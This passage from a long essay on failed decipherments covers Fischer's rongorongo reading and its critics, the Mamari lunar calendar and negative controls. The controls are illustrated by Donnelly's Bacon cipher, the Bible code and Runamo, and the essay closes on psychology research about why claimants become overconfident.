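Other tablets seldom have sign 76. Fischer argued that their carvers had left it out as the script developed, and he estimated that 85 per cent of the whole corpus consisted of such chants. This removed most of what could have contradicted him. On the Staff, a wrong division into threes would put sign 76 in the wrong place, but a reader can cut any text without the sign into threes.

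Even on the Staff, Robinson found that at most 63 of 113 sequences fully obeyed the pattern. Sign 76 also occurs alone, doubled, and attached to the second or third sign of a group. Konstantin Pozdniakov, a Russian specialist in the script, and his father Igor remarked that one could just as easily find the sun copulating with the fish. They calculated that the four signs in Fischer's main example make up 20 per cent of the corpus. If each accounts for about 5 per cent, chance alone would put a given one of them directly after a given other about 37 times in 15,000 signs.

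Guy objected to the language. Fischer got "all the birds" by reading the hand as *ma'u*, "to take", and then as the similar-sounding *mau*, a plural marker. But *mau* marks the plural in Tahitian, not in Rapanui, and it goes before the noun, whereas Fischer put it after. No Polynesian myth tells of birds and fish producing the sun. Fischer cited a verse of *Atua Matariri* in which land and a fish produce the sun, but that is an English translation by Alexander Salmon, the landowner who took down Ure's words, and it does not match what he took down. Métraux translated the same verse as the moon and darkness producing the sun.

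In 1957 Nikolai Butinov and Yuri Knorozov, whose work had opened the way to the decipherment of Maya, had already published a different reading of sign 76. They studied about fifteen signs on the Small Santiago Tablet, where the sign that ends one group reappears at the start of the next, as the names would in "King A, son of B; King B, son of C". Sign 76 would then mean "son of", and the Staff would consist mostly of names. Guy pointed out that under Fischer's rule the same passage describes a turtle copulating with a man to produce a turtle, and then a shark doing the same to produce a shark. Nobody has confirmed Butinov and Knorozov's reading, but many specialists think it plausible.

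Guy compared Fischer's reasoning to arguing that because dogs and tables both have four legs, tables wag their tails. The signs on the Staff and the beings in the chant both come in threes, but the entries in a genealogy or a list of offerings might too.

Sproat tested the claim about the missing sign. If the other tablets contain the same chants without sign 76, deleting it from the Staff should make more passages match. He searched the corpus by computer for similar sequences, first with sign 76 and then without it, and the Staff stood apart from the other texts both times. Fischer's extension to the rest of the corpus therefore failed this test, though the result does not identify what the Staff is about. Guy published his case in 1998, and Fischer's *Reply to Jacques Guy* appeared in the same journal that year.

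Fischer had by then also announced a reading of the Phaistos Disc, and wrote that nobody had "ever deciphered two wholly different historical scripts before". The Maya specialist Michael Coe reviewed both claims in *Phallus and fallacy* (Times Higher Education, 1998). For the Disc, Fischer had assumed that Linear A was Greek, matched 18 signs of the Disc with Linear A signs, and found further values by acrophony. One passage of the resulting Greek text begins, in his translation, "Safeguard me, Idaians: I am sore afraid". Coe doubted the 18 matches, reported that Chadwick was unconvinced, and compared the translation to Kircher's.

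Coe doubted that Fischer's reading of rongorongo was a decipherment, because Fischer had not matched any sign with a definite sound or word in Rapanui. He concluded that Fischer had talked himself, and a few others, into "believing in a decipherment that never was". The archaeologist Paul Bahn, however, had endorsed the reading in both *Nature* and *New Scientist* in 1996.

### The moon on the Mamari tablet

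In 1958 Barthel made the much smaller claim that about three lines of the Mamari tablet were a lunar calendar. *The lunar calendar of Tablet Mamari* (Guy 1990) calls the calendar the only rongorongo text whose general meaning is known "beyond reasonable doubt", and most specialists agree.

The passage has 29 crescents arranged around a picture that Guy takes for the full moon, which makes 30 nights. A sequence of four signs, ending in a fish, occurs eight times and divides the nights into groups. The fish has its head up in the four sequences before the full moon and down in the four after it, which fits the moon's waxing and waning.

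This might still be a coincidence of the kind that misled Fischer, but the islanders' names for the nights of the moon provide a check. Thomson recorded a list of them in 1886, seventy years before anyone connected it with the tablet, and later visitors recorded others. Most nights have their own names, but six in the first half of the month and five just after the full moon are only numbered, as *kokore* one, *kokore* two and so on. On the tablet, several crescents have extra signs beside them, but one run of six and one of five have none, and these runs fall where the numbered nights do.

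Thomson's reliability can be checked too. His list of months had thirteen names where others had twelve, and Métraux thought Thomson had put one in the wrong place. Guy calculated the dates of the new moons for 1885 to 1887 and found that Thomson's months fitted 1886, if the islanders had added a leap month that year.

Guy thinks the calendar passage is a rule for deciding when to add an extra night to the month, whereas Gordon and Michael Berthin think the text after the calendar does this. Guy has also suggested sounds for a few of the extra signs, but nobody can read the passage aloud. As with KU-RO in Linear A, scholars know what the text is for because numbers that don't depend on the reading support it, even though no sign value is secure.

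The lunar calendar on the Mamari tablet also provides a test for other readings, since a correct one should show that the passage is about the moon. The ethnographer Irina Fedorova gave each sign one fixed word, a stricter rule than most claimants accept. Her version of the calendar begins "a root, a root, a root" and goes on to tubers and yams. She herself called the result "worthy of a maniac". Her strictness is to her credit, because it made the failure obvious.

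Newer claims about astronomy on the tablets have less support. *The Ancient Astronomy of Easter Island* (2016) concludes "with confidence" that the island's astronomy has become the main clue to the script. In the Independent Media Institute's *The Unexpected Path to the Mamari Tablet* (2025), a newcomer describes how a line with 30 repeating sequences suggested a calendar based on the stars. Thirty repeating sequences would fit a lunar calendar at least as well.

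Better knowledge of the night names would help more. *Computational analysis reveals historical trajectory of East-Polynesian lunar calendars* (2025) compares 49 lists of these names from across East Polynesia and groups the Rapa Nui lists with those from Mangareva and the Marquesas. Those islands are therefore a good place to look for older forms of the Rapa Nui names, which anyone testing sound values for the signs would need.

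### Why more text has not been enough

Statistical work on rongorongo began with repeated passages. During the Second World War three students in Leningrad, led by Boris Kudrjavtsev, noticed that two tablets in a museum there carried nearly the same text, and they later found it on a third. If two copies have slightly different signs in the same place, the signs are probably variants, like a printed and a handwritten *a*. Barthel had given separate numbers to many such variants and to many signs that carvers had fused together. Pozdniakov used about a hundred shared phrases to identify these variants and fused signs, and by 2007 he and his father had reduced the 600 shapes to 52 signs that account for 99.7 per cent of the texts they studied.

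Rapanui has ten consonants and five vowels, so a syllabary for it would need 10 × 5 + 5 = 55 signs, very close to the 52 assumed here for rongorongo. A key for 52 signs has about 226 bits. With the redundancy Barber used for the Phaistos Disc, 2.33 bits per sign, the unicity distance is about 97 signs. Even if half the corpus is repetition, the rest is more than 75 times that length. Rapanui may be much less redundant than English, but not by a factor of 75. If rongorongo were a plain syllabary for Rapanui, the corpus would be long enough to confirm the right key and rule out wrong ones.

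Shannon's formula assumes that the eavesdropper knows what kind of cipher he has, but nobody knows what kind of script rongorongo is. The Pozdniakovs found that the sign frequencies fit neither a pure syllabary nor a script made only of word signs. Butinov and Knorozov had earlier looked for signs as common as the little grammatical words of Polynesian, such as the Rapanui article *te*, and found none. But they used Barthel's uncorrected numbering, which splits common signs into rarer ones, so their result is weaker than it looks.

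Statistics can settle some questions about form. *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods* (2026) tests whether the lines run in a consistent direction by reversing lines at random in 999 different ways and measuring, with several compression techniques, whether the altered text is less orderly than the original. The evidence for a consistent direction holds when the three tablets with the same text are left out, so it does not depend on copies. But an orderly sequence need not record speech. Raghavendra's invented seal emblems also had regular patterns, though they did not represent sounds.

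### Whether it is writing, and how old

Fischer believed that the islanders invented rongorongo after 20 November 1770, when Spanish officers had island leaders put marks on a document that gave the island to Spain. Coe thought this left too little time, because within 94 years the islanders would have had to devise a complex script, teach it in schools and carve hundreds of tablets.

Ferrara and colleagues radiocarbon-dated four tablets in Rome. Three probably date from the eighteenth or nineteenth century. The fourth, which had held the bishop's cord of hair, was made from a tree felled between about 1493 and 1509, more than two centuries before the first Europeans arrived in the 1720s. The researchers suggest that the islanders may have invented writing independently, as people did in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica.

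Radiocarbon dating shows when the tree grew, not when the wood was carved. The wood seems to be from an African species that never grew on the island, and it could already have been old when it arrived as driftwood or as part of a European ship. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the date is only the earliest possible one for the carving, but they still think the carver did not work much later. Gorman and Sproat, in *Was rongorongo an independent invention of writing?*, reply that nobody has explained how African wood could have reached the island before the eighteenth century. The early date is therefore possible but unsupported.

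Gorman and Sproat have a more basic objection. They reserve the word "writing" for systems whose signs stand for sounds. Many societies have invented signs that carry meaning, but very few have discovered that a sign can stand for a sound. Ferrara and colleagues see evidence of language in the long sequences, the fused signs and the carvers' corrections, but a memory aid could have all three. Gorman and Sproat ask why no one has deciphered rongorongo if it is a true script with so much text and a known language. They note that if it was a memory aid, any attempt to read its sounds must fail. The argument has some force, though the tablets may use an archaic or ritual language that differs a good deal from anything on record.

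The most recent serious attempt, by Albert Davletshin in 2022, looks for places where different signs replace each other in the same phrase, on the theory that one spells by sound what the other writes as a whole word. Coe had found this kind of evidence lacking in Fischer's work. Davletshin concluded that the language was East Polynesian, but Gorman and Sproat find his readings very few and many of them "equivocal at best".

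## Trying a method on text it should not be able to read

If rongorongo was only a memory aid, its signs have no sounds to recover. A decipherer with loose enough rules could still publish a fluent reading, and nothing in the reading would expose the mistake. One way to expose it is to run a negative control, which means applying the same rules, with every choice they allow, to material that cannot contain the message. Chemists run a negative control when they test clean water alongside a sample they suspect of containing arsenic. If the test also finds arsenic in the clean water, its result for the sample cannot be trusted.

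Control texts also set an upper limit on how strongly a successful reading supports a claim. Suppose a method gives a sensible reading for 95 out of 100 texts that cannot hold the message. Even if it never fails on texts that do, success on the disputed text multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If only one control text in 100 gives a sensible reading, success can multiply the odds by up to 100.

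The control material should resemble the disputed text in everything except the message. The control for the 2026 Voynich glossary did not meet this standard because it consisted of random signs. Ugraśravas's reading of the United States Constitution as Sanskrit was a better control for the Indus reading, because the Constitution is a real text that is certainly not in Sanskrit.

### Bacon's hidden history

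In *The Great Cryptogram* (1888), the Minnesota politician Ignatius Donnelly claimed that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays and hid a history of his own times in them. Donnelly assembled this history from whole words in the plays, which he selected by counting.

The newspaper editor J. Gilpin Pyle explained Donnelly's procedure in *The Little Cryptogram* (1888). Donnelly started from one of five "root numbers": 505, 506, 513, 516 or 523. He then added or subtracted "modifiers", mostly counts of the words in some column or part of a page, and used the result to count down from the top of a column or up from the bottom. For example, 516 − 167 − 22 = 327. The 327th word from the bottom of one column, after an adjustment for ten bracketed and hyphenated words, is "seas", and the 327th from the bottom of another is "ill". Donnelly read them together as "Cecil", a minister of Elizabeth I.

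Donnelly could reach almost any word he wanted, although his method looks like strict arithmetic. He had 34 modifiers from the first two pages alone, and subtracting pairs of them from the root number 516 gives 530 usable numbers. Each can be counted from either end of a column, which makes 1,060 ways to land on a word in a column of about 500. With all five root numbers, there are about ten ways to reach each word.

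Donnelly would not explain where the root numbers came from, because he feared that someone else would extract the rest of the story and publish it first. A reviewer in The Spectator complained in May 1888 that he had given only "a half-account of his methods". Nobody could therefore repeat his procedure exactly, but Pyle applied the part Donnelly had shown to six pages of *Hamlet*, using only two of the root numbers and nine modifiers. He extracted a message that "Donnelly, the author, politician and mountebanke" would work out the secret of the play, and that "The Sage is a daysie." (Donnelly's nickname was the Sage of Nininger.) Pyle formed the name "Donnelly" from "don'd" and "nill he".

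Pyle made up some of his own rules, such as which contractions count as two words, and his message has only about twenty words, whereas Donnelly's narrative runs for many pages. The extra length does not make Donnelly's method more credible. If he can reach almost any word at each step, a thousand words are no harder to produce than twenty. Pyle also wondered why Bacon would go to such trouble to record that Shakespeare had gout in his great toe. A second refutation, Nicholson's *No cipher in Shakespeare*, appeared in London the same year.

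### The Friedmans' conditions

William Friedman, who had made fun of Newbold's Voynich anagrams, and his wife, Elizebeth, judged the Shakespeare ciphers in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957) as they would have judged any other solution. *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher*, a web page that applies their methods, lists the conditions. The hidden text must be grammatical and make sense in the language its author supposedly used, but it need not be true, since a cipher can conceal a lie. The keys may be complicated, but they must be unambiguous, and anyone who knows the rules must be able to apply them without bending them. David Hurley, who reviewed the book, adds that two cryptanalysts working independently should reach identical answers.

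Donnelly's cipher fails the condition about keys, because he chose a new sum for each word. The *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a romance printed in 1499, contains a message that meets all the conditions. The large capitals that open its chapters, taken in order, spell *Poliam frater Franciscus Columna peramavit*, "Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia". The reader has nothing to choose. At the redundancy of English, 3.2 bits per letter, a random string of 38 letters has about one chance in 10^36 of making sense. Even if somebody had tried a million other rules first, the odds against an accident would still be about 10^30 to one.

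A claimant can also run a control and then disregard the result. In *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, the independent scholar Richard Shapiro gives the example of R. L. Winnick, who argued in 2009 that Shakespeare had hidden the name of the Earl of Southampton, Henry Wriothesley, in the *Sonnets*. Winnick's evidence was that three of the more than 2,100 lines contain every letter of WRIOTHESLEY twice over. He checked sonnets by other poets and found such lines about as often. He should then have dropped the claim, but he replied that in Shakespeare's lines the letters stand close together and that the three lines are especially important as poetry. These criteria could have been fair if he had chosen them before checking the other poets and then applied them to those poets too. Shapiro calls them special pleading, because a claimant can nearly always find some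 feature that sets the favoured text apart.

### The Bible code

The Bible code is a harder case than Donnelly's cipher because the people who announced it ran a negative control, and the claim passed. Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published it in *Statistical Science* in 1994. They searched the Hebrew text of Genesis for words spelled by letters at equal intervals, such as every fiftieth letter. Such words turn up in any long text. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999), McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues found "mail" and "bombs" close together in the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to his victims. Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg claimed that related words in Genesis lie closer together than chance allows.

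Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg took 32 rabbis from an encyclopedia, all of whom lived long after Genesis was written. They listed several names for each rabbi and several ways of writing the day and month of his birth or death. A program measured how close the names lay to the dates and combined the distances into one score. It then shuffled the dates among the rabbis a million times and recalculated the score each time. Only about four of the shuffles did as well as the true pairing. Because there were four versions of the score, they multiplied the best result by four, which gave the published figure of about 1 in 60,000.

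The 32 rabbis were a second sample. The researchers had already reported the effect with 34 better-known rabbis, and the Harvard statistician Persi Diaconis had asked for "a fresh experiment on fresh famous people". As a control, they tested 78,064 letters of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, the same length as Genesis, and did not find the effect. The journal's referees were "baffled", and its editor offered the paper to readers as a puzzle.

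But this control tested only the finished list of names, and somebody had chosen those names from a much longer list. McKay and colleagues illustrate the choice with an American president, who could be listed as John F. Kennedy, Jack Kennedy, JFK, Mr President or plain Kennedy. Rabbis have even more names, because writers often refer to them by acronyms and some names, such as "Horowitz", have two common Hebrew spellings. The 1994 list gave each rabbi between one and eleven names, and overall it used fewer than half of those available. S. Z. Havlin, the bibliographer who certified that he had drawn it up, said he had used his scholarly judgement and might decide some cases differently another time.

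Sixteen yes-or-no decisions about names would produce 65,536 different lists. If their scores were independent, we would expect about one list to reach the 1-in-60,000 level by chance. The lists overlap, so their scores are not independent and this is only a rough guide. But small changes to the list had large effects. Including one of the 102 names improved the result tenfold, and removing the five most influential names made it 860 times weaker. Removing four of the 32 rabbis weakened it to 1 in 30.

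Dror Bar-Natan and Brendan McKay therefore gave *War and Peace* the same advantage. They kept 83 of the names, dropped 20 and added 29, and argued that each change was no more doubtful than choices in the original list. For example, they used the other spelling of Horowitz. With the new list, *War and Peace* gave a result of one in a million, and Genesis gave nothing of interest. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar at Havlin's university, found "no essential difference" in quality between the two lists.

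This proves that the freedom was large enough to produce the result, but not that anyone used it. McKay and colleagues tested that separately by looking for signs of selection in the original experiment. They made many small changes to its distance measure and date formats. If the pattern were in Genesis, arbitrary changes should have strengthened the result roughly as often as they weakened it, but nearly all of them weakened it. They concluded that the data had been fitted to the test but did not speculate about how.

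The table gives their results for eight Hebrew ways of writing a day and month, with literal translations. Each figure is the share of shuffled pairings that did at least as well as the true pairing on the best of the four scores.

| Form of the date | In the 1994 paper? | 34 rabbis | 32 rabbis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 May" | yes | 0.17 | 0.00002 |
| "in 1 May" | yes | 0.000008 | 0.009 |
| "1 in May" | yes | 0.006 | 0.009 |
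| "in 1 in May" | no | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| "1 of May" ("of" as a prefix) | no | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| "in 1 of May" ("of" as a prefix) | no | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| "1 of May" ("of" as a word) | no | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| "in 1 of May" ("of" as a word) | no | 0.47 | 0.14 |

All three forms in the 1994 paper do very well on at least one list, and none of the other five does. If the code uses only those three forms, as a believer could argue, the researchers must have happened to choose exactly the right ones.

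Witztum objected that the *War and Peace* list broke the rules behind the original list. According to McKay and colleagues, most of those rules first appeared in a letter Havlin wrote nine or ten years after the lists, and the original list did not follow them consistently. Nobody can tell whether rules written down so late guided the choices or only justified them.

To settle the matter, McKay and colleagues asked Simcha Emanuel, a historian at Tel Aviv University, to list names for the same 32 rabbis without consulting the 1994 list. With his names, 23 per cent of shuffles did as well as the true pairing on the best of the four scores. For a new group of 26 rabbis, the figure was 40 per cent. Emanuel then compiled names for a corrected list of 33 rabbis, trying to follow the practices of the first list, and the figure was 25 per cent. After the team pointed out differences in style and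 he adjusted the names, it dropped to 1.7 per cent. The 1994 paper's correction for using four scores raises that to 6.6 per cent, which is unremarkable. The team admitted that this last version was less independent because they had intervened.

### A poem in the cracks at Runamo

In the Runamo affair, the most important choices came before anyone tried to read a sign. Runamo is a rock in Blekinge, in southern Sweden. A dyke, a strip of dark volcanic stone about 80 feet long and at most ten inches wide, crosses the rock and is full of cracks. The medieval historian Saxo Grammaticus took the cracks for an inscription that the legendary king Harald Wartooth had ordered in memory of his father. Saxo also reported that a twelfth-century Danish king had sent men to read it, but they failed.

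The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences sent a commission there in 1833. Ødegaard (1994), in *Mellem sagnhistorie, videnskab og nationalpolitik*, describes how the commission tried to be objective. The geologist Johan Georg Forchhammer, who knew nothing about runes, decided which lines were man-made and marked them in chalk. The painter Christian Christensen then drew those lines boldly and the other cracks faintly. Finnur Magnússon, an Icelandic expert on runes, started to interpret the drawing only after that.

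For ten months Magnússon could make nothing of the inscription. On 22 May 1834 he tried reading it from right to left and "immediately" recognised a form of Harald's name. By treating many of the figures as bind runes, which combine several letters in one sign, he found a whole poem. *Reading Runes at Runamo* (Beach Combing, 2011) prints a translation, in which the speaker asks the gods to destroy the enemy and to "Grant Harald / A great Victory". Magnússon was impressed that the poem followed the rules of Old Norse alliterative verse, but he had translated a lot of such verse, so the metre could easily have come from him. The poem also contradicted Saxo, who had said that the inscription was about Harald's father.

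Magnússon's 1841 book on Runamo has 743 pages. In *Runamo*, a review of a modern history of the affair, Bennike counts 341 pages on the interpretation of these runes alone. Three years after the book came out, Jens Jacob Worsaae, a Danish archaeologist in his early twenties, went to the rock with another artist. He found that Christensen's drawing left out some cracks and gave the supposed runes neat, even outlines that they did not have. He could see no difference between the "carved" lines and the natural ones, and other dykes in the area had the same kind of cracks. He also had a plaster cast made and exhibited in Copenhagen so people could check for themselves. Ødegaard concludes that Magnússon had been trying to interpret Forchhammer's chalk marks.

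The commission could have run a negative control. Burman Becker recounts in *Herinnering aan het Runamo-opschrift* (1868) that its members visited another dyke, at Maklamo, while workmen cleaned the rock at Runamo. They saw figures and lines there too, and declared them natural. Forchhammer used a comparison of this kind to support his view that some of the lines at Runamo were man-made. He could have chalked the most rune-like cracks at Maklamo, had Christensen draw them in the same way, and given Magnússon both drawings without saying which was which. If Magnússon had found verse in both, he would have known his method was at fault.

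The division of labour meant to prevent bias also left nobody responsible for the whole result. When Worsaae's criticism appeared, Forchhammer protested that it was not his fault if Magnússon had taken the figures for runes. Bennike notes that Forchhammer had earlier written in a letter that he was convinced they were runes.

### Young's dinner guests

A badly designed control can also make a correct reading look wrong. Douglas Young used his story about the Oxford dinner guests, whose names all became Greek gods in Linear B spelling, as evidence against Ventris's decipherment. He also said that people had turned scraps of English and Latin into Greek as plausible as anything in Ventris and Chadwick's book, and that some British scholars now did this on train journeys instead of the crossword. This would have been a serious objection if it had come from a proper control.

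But the players of Young's game had far more freedom than Ventris. They could take one name at a time and accept any Greek word that fitted it, and the word didn't have to make sense in any other text. Ventris and Chadwick had to find words that suited the pictures and numbers beside them on the tablets. Young also did not report how often the game failed.

Palaima replied by listing the spellings that the guests' names would have had to match, such as *po-se-da-o* for Poseidon and *a-ta-na* for Athena. He then checked the names of five more critics or sceptics of the decipherment. Neither those names nor Young's gives the name of a god. This answers the dinner story well, but it does not answer Young's wider claim, because Palaima looked only for gods and not for ordinary Greek words.

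Critics complained that one Linear B spelling can stand for several Greek words, but the Cypriot syllabary has much the same ambiguity, and people on Cyprus used it to write Greek for at least 500 years. The objection cannot be right, because it would also rule out Cypriot Greek. Palaima compares Young's game to the old joke that *ghoti* spells "fish", with the *gh* of "tough" and the *ti* of "action". In English, *gh* never has the *f* sound at the beginning of a word, so the joke works only if you ignore where the letters stand.

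A fair version of Young's test would use the tablets themselves. The tester would first decide what counts as a word that suits its tablet, then shuffle Ventris's sign values among the signs, keeping his spelling rules and the same Greek dictionary. The tester would apply Ventris's values and many shuffled sets to the whole corpus and publish every score, including the number of words that made no sense under Ventris's values.

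## Why claimants are sure and why their claims spread

Few of the claimants described so far tested their methods on a text that could not contain the message, and most saw no need to because they were already certain. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of certainty since 1960, and the results explain part of it. The rest arises after a claim is announced, because hardly anyone has a reason to check it.

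### More to read, but no better answers

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp asked eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates to judge the personality of a man called Joseph Kidd from a written case study. According to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, they read the case in four parts, covering Kidd's life from childhood to army service and after. After each part they answered the same questions, each with five possible answers, and estimated how likely they were to be right.

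After the first part they got 26 per cent of the answers right, when guessing would have given 20 per cent, and their average confidence was 33 per cent. After the fourth part they got 28 per cent right, but their average confidence had risen to 53 per cent. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students'.

The study used a single case and 32 readers, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. Decipherers also work without this feedback. Someone who studies the Phaistos Disc for twenty years learns a great deal about Minoan Crete. That knowledge can make a reading feel better founded, but very little of it helps determine whether a particular sign stood for *ka*.

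People are most overconfident on hard questions, and how to read an undeciphered script is a very hard one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff showed people children's drawings and asked whether each came from Europe or Asia. The answers were right 53 per cent of the time, close to chance, but average confidence was 68 per cent. On questions that people get right about 80 per cent of the time, confidence nearly matches accuracy, and on easier ones people tend to be underconfident.

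Extreme certainty is also a poor guide to accuracy. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on their answer. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 were right 73 per cent of the time, and those given odds of 10,000 to 1 or more were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time. People meant these odds seriously, since 39 out of 42 were willing to bet money on the answers they rated at 50 to 1 or better. The claimant who gave "99.8% confidence" for a Venetian reading of the Voynich manuscript was claiming odds of about 500 to 1, and may well have been ready to bet on it.

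Confidence is also a poor guide to which of several people is right, so an editor learns little from which of three rival decipherers sounds surest. In 1984 Plous and Philip Zimbardo published a survey in *Psychology Today* with ten descriptions of American or Soviet military actions and policies, with the countries' names removed. About 3,500 readers tried to say which country was which. They averaged 4.9 out of 10, and the most confident averaged 5.1. These were magazine readers who chose to reply, and the questions were unusually hard, but choosing between readings of the Phaistos Disc is hard too.

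### Wason's three numbers

Oskamp's readers could not test their answers, but Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, gave people a problem that let them test their ideas as often as they liked. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them each time whether the set fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt "highly confident".

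In Wason's experiment, a 19-year-old student trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers tested 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. Every set fitted, so she announced that the rule was to add two each time, but the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

Her tests could not have shown her the mistake. Any set that goes up by two is also in ascending order, so she would hear "yes" whether or not her idea was right. She needed to test a set that broke her own rule, such as 1 17 23, because a "yes" to that would have proved her idea wrong.

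Only six of the 29 students gave the right rule the first time. They tried an average of eight sets before announcing it, while the 22 students who first announced a wrong rule tried an average of 3.7. For every ten sets that agreed with their reasons, the six tried an average of about 18 that conflicted with those reasons, and the 22 tried about two. Fifteen of the 22 tried no conflicting sets.

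The students behaved even more like decipherers after Wason told them they were wrong. In more than half of these cases, the next set they tried still fitted the rule he had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in other words. One had proposed taking a number, doubling it and then tripling it. After five more sets of that kind, the student announced that the second number was "double the first and two-thirds of the third". Wason compared this to magic, where people blame a failed spell on a slip in the pronunciation and go on believing in the spell. Faucounau did something similar with the Disc when he added a final *s* to one word himself, although his decipherment included a sign for it.

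Wason himself noted two possible limits to his result. The students may have been thinking of the number puzzles in intelligence tests, which have one right continuation, and they may have thought his rule too trivial to consider. Ten of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule gave the right one on their next attempt, so a single correction was often enough.

Wason's rule was broader than any obvious guess, so tests that agreed with the guess always passed. If the rule had been "even numbers in increasing order" and a student had guessed "even numbers", a set such as 8 4 6 would have agreed with the guess and failed. Looking for more cases that fit is therefore useful if the next case can fail. Each new word is a real test for a decipherer who keeps the sign values fixed. If the values can vary, the word may fit even when the reading is wrong, as the number sets did for Wason's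 students.

People also seem to test other people's ideas better than their own. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but reasoned differently when they also had to come up with them. This supports Robinson's advice that someone other than the decipherer should apply a decipherment to new texts.

### When the feedback has nothing to do with the answer

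The social psychologist Alex Bavelas designed an experiment that gave people plenty of feedback, some of it worthless. thefinance.sg (2014) reprints part of the description in Paul Watzlawick's book *How Real Is Real?* Two people, A and B, separated by a partition, look at slides of healthy and sick cells and have to learn by trial and error to tell them apart. Each presses a button marked "Healthy" or "Sick", and a light then shows "Right" or "Wrong". A's lights are truthful, but B's lights show whether A guessed right, regardless of what B guessed.

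By Watzlawick's account, A usually learned to recognise most of the cells using a few simple rules. B, trying to make sense of signals unrelated to his own answers, built up a subtle and complicated theory. When the two compared notes, A was impressed by B's theory, adopted some of its ideas, and did worse on a second test. Watzlawick wrote for general readers and did not give the data needed to check this, so the experiment is more an illustration than a proof.

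It is a good illustration, though, because a decipherer is in B's position whenever a dictionary would supply matches for any set of sign values. With Raghavendra's keys, most of the invented seal inscriptions split into dictionary words, although the emblems did not represent sounds. Anyone who had found one of those keys by hand would have seen thousands of matches that seemed to confirm it, as the "Right" light seemed to confirm B's guesses.

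Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued in 1978 that ordinary working life can mislead people in a related way, because they mostly see the results of the choices they acted on. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants could do a job, and an employer with no ability to judge them hires 20. About 14 do well, which looks like a fair record. The employer never learns that about 56 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, or that choosing at random would have worked equally well. If the firm trains its hires, more of them succeed and the employer becomes more confident.

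A decipherer's rejected readings disappear in the same way. Newbold rearranged his letters until they made Latin, and he recorded only those arrangements as readings. After some years he had a long list of successes. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that some kinds of experience raise confidence without raising accuracy, and that extensive practice reduces overconfidence when it comes with clear, immediate feedback.

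A better-known experiment on false patterns has not held up. In 2008 Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported in *Science* that people who feel they lack control see patterns that are not there. In one of their experiments, people looked at grainy pictures, some of which showed nothing. Those who had first received random feedback on a puzzle reported more objects in the empty pictures than those who had not. But Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder ran a series of similar experiments, published in 2018, and found that making people feel less in control did not lead them to see more patterns. The original finding is therefore not a sound basis for explaining why people believe their decipherments.

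### When expert intuition deserves trust

Many of the people in this history were experts. Kircher knew more Coptic than almost anyone in Europe, and Gordon knew the Semitic languages very well. In a joint 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors in judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders make good decisions within seconds, agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust on two conditions. The field has to be regular enough for there to be something to learn, and the expert has to have had long practice in it with feedback. They also agreed that an expert's feeling of certainty is not a reliable sign that these conditions hold.

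Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They forecast rain every day, and the next day they find out whether they were right. Plous reports that when American forecasters gave a particular chance of rain, it rained almost exactly that often. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. By contrast, doctors in one study were much too sure of their pneumonia diagnoses.

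Nobody can practise decipherment by making a hundred attempts and learning from the results, because there are not enough scripts. Champollion and Ventris each deciphered one. Experts do get practice in related skills. Scholars who have read thousands of Greek inscriptions have good reason to trust their sense of whether a sentence is Greek, but this doesn't tell them whether they were right to assign the value *pa* to a sign.

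*The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* (Farmer, Sproat and Witzel, 2004) names several distinguished scholars who "convinced themselves over long periods" that they had read the Indus inscriptions, in more than half a dozen languages. They include Bedřich Hrozný, the chief decipherer of Hittite, and the archaeologist Walter Fairservis. In 1969 a Finnish team led by Asko Parpola announced that it had broken the Indus code with the help of a computer. The announcement briefly convinced even Chadwick. It also convinced Fairservis, who had nearly given up the idea that the signs recorded a language. He spent his last twenty years as what the paper calls one of the most extreme of the would-be decipherers.

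Farmer and colleagues are defending their own thesis that the Indus signs did not record speech. If they are right, every one of these readings is wrong. Other scholars dispute the thesis, but even if the signs are writing, the readings in half a dozen languages cannot all be right, so most of these experts were mistaken.

### The people who gave up

Nobody has run these experiments on decipherers. The subjects were mostly students or other volunteers who spent an hour or so on problems they had not chosen, whereas Faucounau worked on the Phaistos Disc for decades. The effects may be stronger or weaker in people who devote themselves to an unread script than in psychology students.

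Another, simpler explanation for why claimants are so sure is that people who doubt their readings rarely announce them. Suppose 10,000 people try to read a script, and 9,900 notice that their readings don't work and give up. The other hundred confidently announce solutions. Anyone who knew only the announcements would conclude that unread scripts make people lose their judgement, though nearly everyone who tried had judged correctly.

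People who gave up leave few traces. One of them is the linguist Perono Cacciafoco, who started on Linear A in 1999 at the University of Pisa. He reproduced many earlier attempts to decipher it and tried to do it himself. "I failed. Obviously," he writes in *The lonely life of a glyph-breaker*. He now builds computer tools for others who study the script. Kober, who would not guess the sounds of her Linear B signs in public, and Manly, who wanted Newbold to be right but refuted him, also did not fool themselves.

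Both explanations can be true. The experiments make it plausible that a fair number of solvers will be overconfident, and the most overconfident of them are then the ones who publish. A survey of people who tried to decipher a script and gave up would help show how much each contributes.

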